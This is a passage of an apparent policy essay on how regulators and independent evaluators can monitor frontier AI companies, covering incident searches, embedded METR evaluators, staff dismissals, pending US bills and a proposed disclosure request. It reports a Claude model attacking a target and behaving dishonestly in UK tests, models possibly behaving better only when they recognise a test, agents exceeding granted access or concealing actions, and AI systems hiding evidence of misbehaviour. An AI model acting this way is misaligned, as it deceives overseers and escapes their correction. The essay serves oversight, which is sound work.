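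Finding all four incidents is encouraging, but the search could still have missed many others. A search that catches only 70% of incidents would find four out of four about 24% of the time. If Anthropic designed the search with these four in mind, the result is even weaker evidence. The search did not cover the British incident, which Anthropic promised to assess separately.

It did so in October, in *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident*, and called Claude's conduct "a severe form of dishonesty". The institute published its own follow-up that month, *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident*. In its replays of the scenario, Claude attacked no less often when told that the target was a real and unrelated person, although it often said, when asked separately, that attacking would be harmful. Newer Claude models attacked less but more often said that they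 were being tested, so they may have attacked less because they behave better or only because they recognised the test.

The two accounts describe the conduct as equally serious. Anthropic might have been just as frank if it had held the only records, but it could not have downplayed the incident for long, because the institute had the transcripts. OpenAI faced no such check while it kept quiet about the wiki.

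However, the institute can test only what companies give it. *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (Ruberry, 2026) reported in September that Anthropic had declined to submit its latest model to a leading British safety institute. Whatever Anthropic's reason, a company can withdraw from a voluntary check when it becomes inconvenient.

### Evaluators with desks and laptops

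Frontier companies have started to let some evaluators work inside them, on terms that have changed quickly. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) wrote *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* for METR under an older agreement. They saw only Anthropic's internal report, and Anthropic could have redacted or blocked their review, but did neither.

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that a METR team would get access similar to an employee's. According to the Ukrainian news report *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (Сизов, 2026), six METR staff have company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessors. Anthropic compares them to the resident examiners that regulators place in large banks. Anthropic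 can't veto what METR publishes, but it can require redactions in narrow categories agreed in advance, such as customer data, legal advice and model architecture. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified. Anthropic's other evaluators get less access and more limited rights to publish.

These redaction rights are narrower than the right to remove "any non-public information" from METR's November assessment. It is too early to say how much the public will see under the new terms.

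OpenAI followed in mid-November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which names Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire as assessors. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays.

Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026) cites two people familiar with the talks who said that Anthropic and OpenAI had both sought significant control over the publication of evaluators' findings. Yet the head of Anthropic said in September that evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI soon endorsed "editorial independence". The companies also feared that embedded evaluators would take secrets to rivals, so they discussed having employees watch them at work and preventing anyone embedded at one company from working at another at the same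 time.

The fear has some basis, since METR had two security incidents in 2026. Attackers stole a key that gave access to public models, and later probed METR's systems, though METR believes they reached nothing sensitive. But to judge a model's risks, an evaluator may need the information that companies most want to protect, such as how they train it.

Funding is another difficulty. Anthropic pays the consulting firm Accenture to evaluate it, and Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, notes that Anthropic says pooled or government funding would be better. The experiment with pollution auditors in Gujarat supports that view. METR takes no payment from Anthropic for its assessments, but Anthropic chose METR and can choose someone else next time.

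Qualified evaluators are also scarce. METR raised about $71 million in commitments in six months of 2026. Even so, Haggstrom relays a warning in *The situation we are in* that METR and similar groups feel "woefully under-resourced" and struggle even to read and answer all of developers' safety claims.

### Three dismissals at OpenAI

Embedded evaluators depend on employees who are willing to talk to them. On 9 October 2026, OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for what it called a "breach of trust". The Associated Press reported both sides' accounts in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*.

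OpenAI says an investigation found that the three researchers had broken its policies on handling sensitive information, and that the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". They dispute this and accuse the company of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak said he was told the problem was how he had communicated with METR, but he said talking to METR was his job. In a letter, the three said they feared the company's messages about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety.

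A company has to be able to discipline staff who leak secrets, and outsiders can't tell from these accounts whether that is what happened. But even if OpenAI is entirely right about the facts, the dismissals could discourage reporting, because other employees may not know what they are allowed to disclose. If the chance that someone reports an incident fell from 50% to 20%, the chance of an incident when no one has reported one would be 44%, instead of 33% in the earlier example. A written list of what staff may tell evaluators would make the rules clearer and cost a company very little.

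### Choosing between monitoring designs

The arrangements described so far fall into five broad designs, with resident inspectors so far present only by invitation:

| Design | What it does best | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Voluntary reports | Cover new topics quickly | The company chooses what to leave out |
| Reports with outside checks | Expose weak arguments and misleading wording | The checker may see only what the company provides |
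| Compulsory reports | Get answers from reluctant companies | A company can interpret the questions narrowly |
| Resident inspectors | Find facts that nobody thought to report | The public sees conclusions without much of the evidence |
| Evidence the company doesn't supply | Tests the other four | Reaches few internal facts |

Independent evidence can check only some of a company's claims, but it can help a monitor judge how far to trust the rest. For example, a company could confidentially file its test scores for a model on the day staff start using it. If the company released the model six months later, outsiders could run the same tests. A large difference in scores would cast doubt on the company's reports about models it never released. The company would need to keep a copy of the original version for this comparison, because it might improve the model before release.

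Compulsory incident reports work best when someone else can find what the company left out. Confidential security testing is safer than a public questionnaire, since truthful answers could help an attacker. Monitoring the pace of research probably requires resident inspectors, because outsiders can see how quickly released models improve but not whether the cause was AI, new staff or more computing power.

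A voluntary inspection, however good, covers only the companies that agree to it. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) assessed the risks from agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, all of which had volunteered. The participants did not include Alibaba, DeepSeek, Mistral or xAI, which had answered neither the Transparency Index nor the safety questionnaire.

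### Voluntary or compulsory?

Voluntary arrangements can move fast. METR started its assessment of Anthropic in August and published it in early November. The assessment addressed a question that few legislators would have thought to ask a few years earlier. The parties can also change terms that don't work, as Anthropic did when it gave up its veto. A company that doesn't fear a fine may also write more frankly, and Anthropic's August report contained many admissions that no law required.

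Compulsory disclosure can make matters worse if it penalises companies for knowing about risks. PulseAugur's *METR proposes greater transparency in frontier AI model development and risks* summarises a METR proposal for companies to share more about their internal models. METR acknowledged that disclosure might lead developers to avoid discovering risks. Requiring companies to run specified tests would reduce this problem, because they could no longer choose to stay ignorant.

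The argument for compulsion is that voluntary arrangements fail when a monitor needs them most. The company picks its evaluator, limits what can be published and can refuse to hand over a model. It may also find it easy to be candid while the news is only mildly alarming. A company that discovered something bad enough to stop a product launch would have far more reason to use its right to redact, or to end the arrangement.

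In 2025, METR advised the US government to prepare to require reports on large training runs and deployments if circumstances warranted it. It also recommended measuring how far leading developers had automated their research. SB 53 and the European rules already cover some of this, but neither puts inspectors inside a company.

Congress has stronger proposals before it. In December 2026, Transformer, a publication about AI policy, compared three of them in *The strongest AI bills yet*. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. None would override stronger state laws, and none has passed.

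- The revised FRONTIER Act, from Representative Lori Trahan, sets no binding federal safety standards.
- Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a company releases an advanced model.
- The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican backer, would place government evaluators inside AI companies. It would also make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties, and let the government require limits on how fast capabilities grow.

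Requiring approval before release gives a regulator strong leverage over a company that wants to sell a model, but less over one that keeps its best model for its own researchers. The SAFE AI Act's evaluators could see such a model, but the Act's liability rule would make admitting an incident more expensive. Under Kaplow and Shavell's condition, companies would then report less unless the evaluators were also likely to discover the incidents themselves.

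Most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would take 18 months to start. If the length of the tasks that models can complete kept doubling every 3.6 months, it would grow 32-fold in that time. Trends like this may not last, but the delay is a good reason to keep the voluntary arrangements running until a law takes effect.

Mandatory disclosure seems most useful for a short list of basic questions that stay much the same from year to year, such as which models exist, when staff began using them and what serious incidents occurred. Evaluators can explore newer questions, such as how much AI speeds up research, until somebody knows how to word them precisely.

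### A request for internal-model information

The Future of Life Institute's *FLI AI Safety Index 2025 Survey* (2025) told companies that it would let them "showcase" additional information about their safety practices. That is a reasonable way to encourage volunteers, but it invites good news. A regulator that wanted to know about unreleased models could send this request instead:

| Feature | Wording | Part of the visibility formula it raises |
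|---|---|---|
| Who must answer | Every company on the attached list; write "none" if you have no such models | Share of models held by respondents |
| Confidentiality | Details go only to the regulator, which publishes totals and names any company that doesn't answer | Share held by respondents, and share they list |
| What to list | Each model or new version that at least 50 employees could use before its public release, or without one, between 1 January and 30 June 2027 | Share they list |
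| Inspection | An inspector will compare your list with access records for ten dates chosen at random | Share they list |
| Facts about each model | First date of internal use, date of any release, scores on three named tests, and whether it could change code without a person's approval | Share of entries that are correct |
| Repeat tests | The inspector will rerun the tests on one model of the inspector's choice | Share of entries that are correct |

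Suppose the companies have 40 such models in total. In a voluntary survey, the companies that respond hold 30 of the models, list 12 of those 30 and describe nine of the 12 correctly. The visible share is 0.75 × 0.4 × 0.75, or 22.5%.

In this invented example, a legal duty that made every company respond but changed nothing else would raise the visible share to 30%. If comparison with access records then doubled the share of models listed, from 40% to 80%, the visible share would reach 60%. Repeat tests that raised accuracy from 75% to 90% would bring it to 72%. The comparison helps most here because incomplete lists account for more of the missing models than refusals or errors do.

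Under the request, companies would report incidents separately, since one model may have none and another may have dozens. They would list every case in which an agent used access it had not been given or concealed what it had done, even if nobody was harmed. They would also state how many agent runs they had searched and how they had searched them, so that the regulator could distinguish a company that searched ten million runs and found no incidents from one that had not searched.

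The regulator should also ask how many models fell just below the threshold, with 10 to 49 users. The access records need protection too, because METR warned in October 2026 that AI systems had started to cover up evidence of their own misbehaviour. An inspector should therefore compare the list with records that neither the company's managers nor its AI agents can edit.
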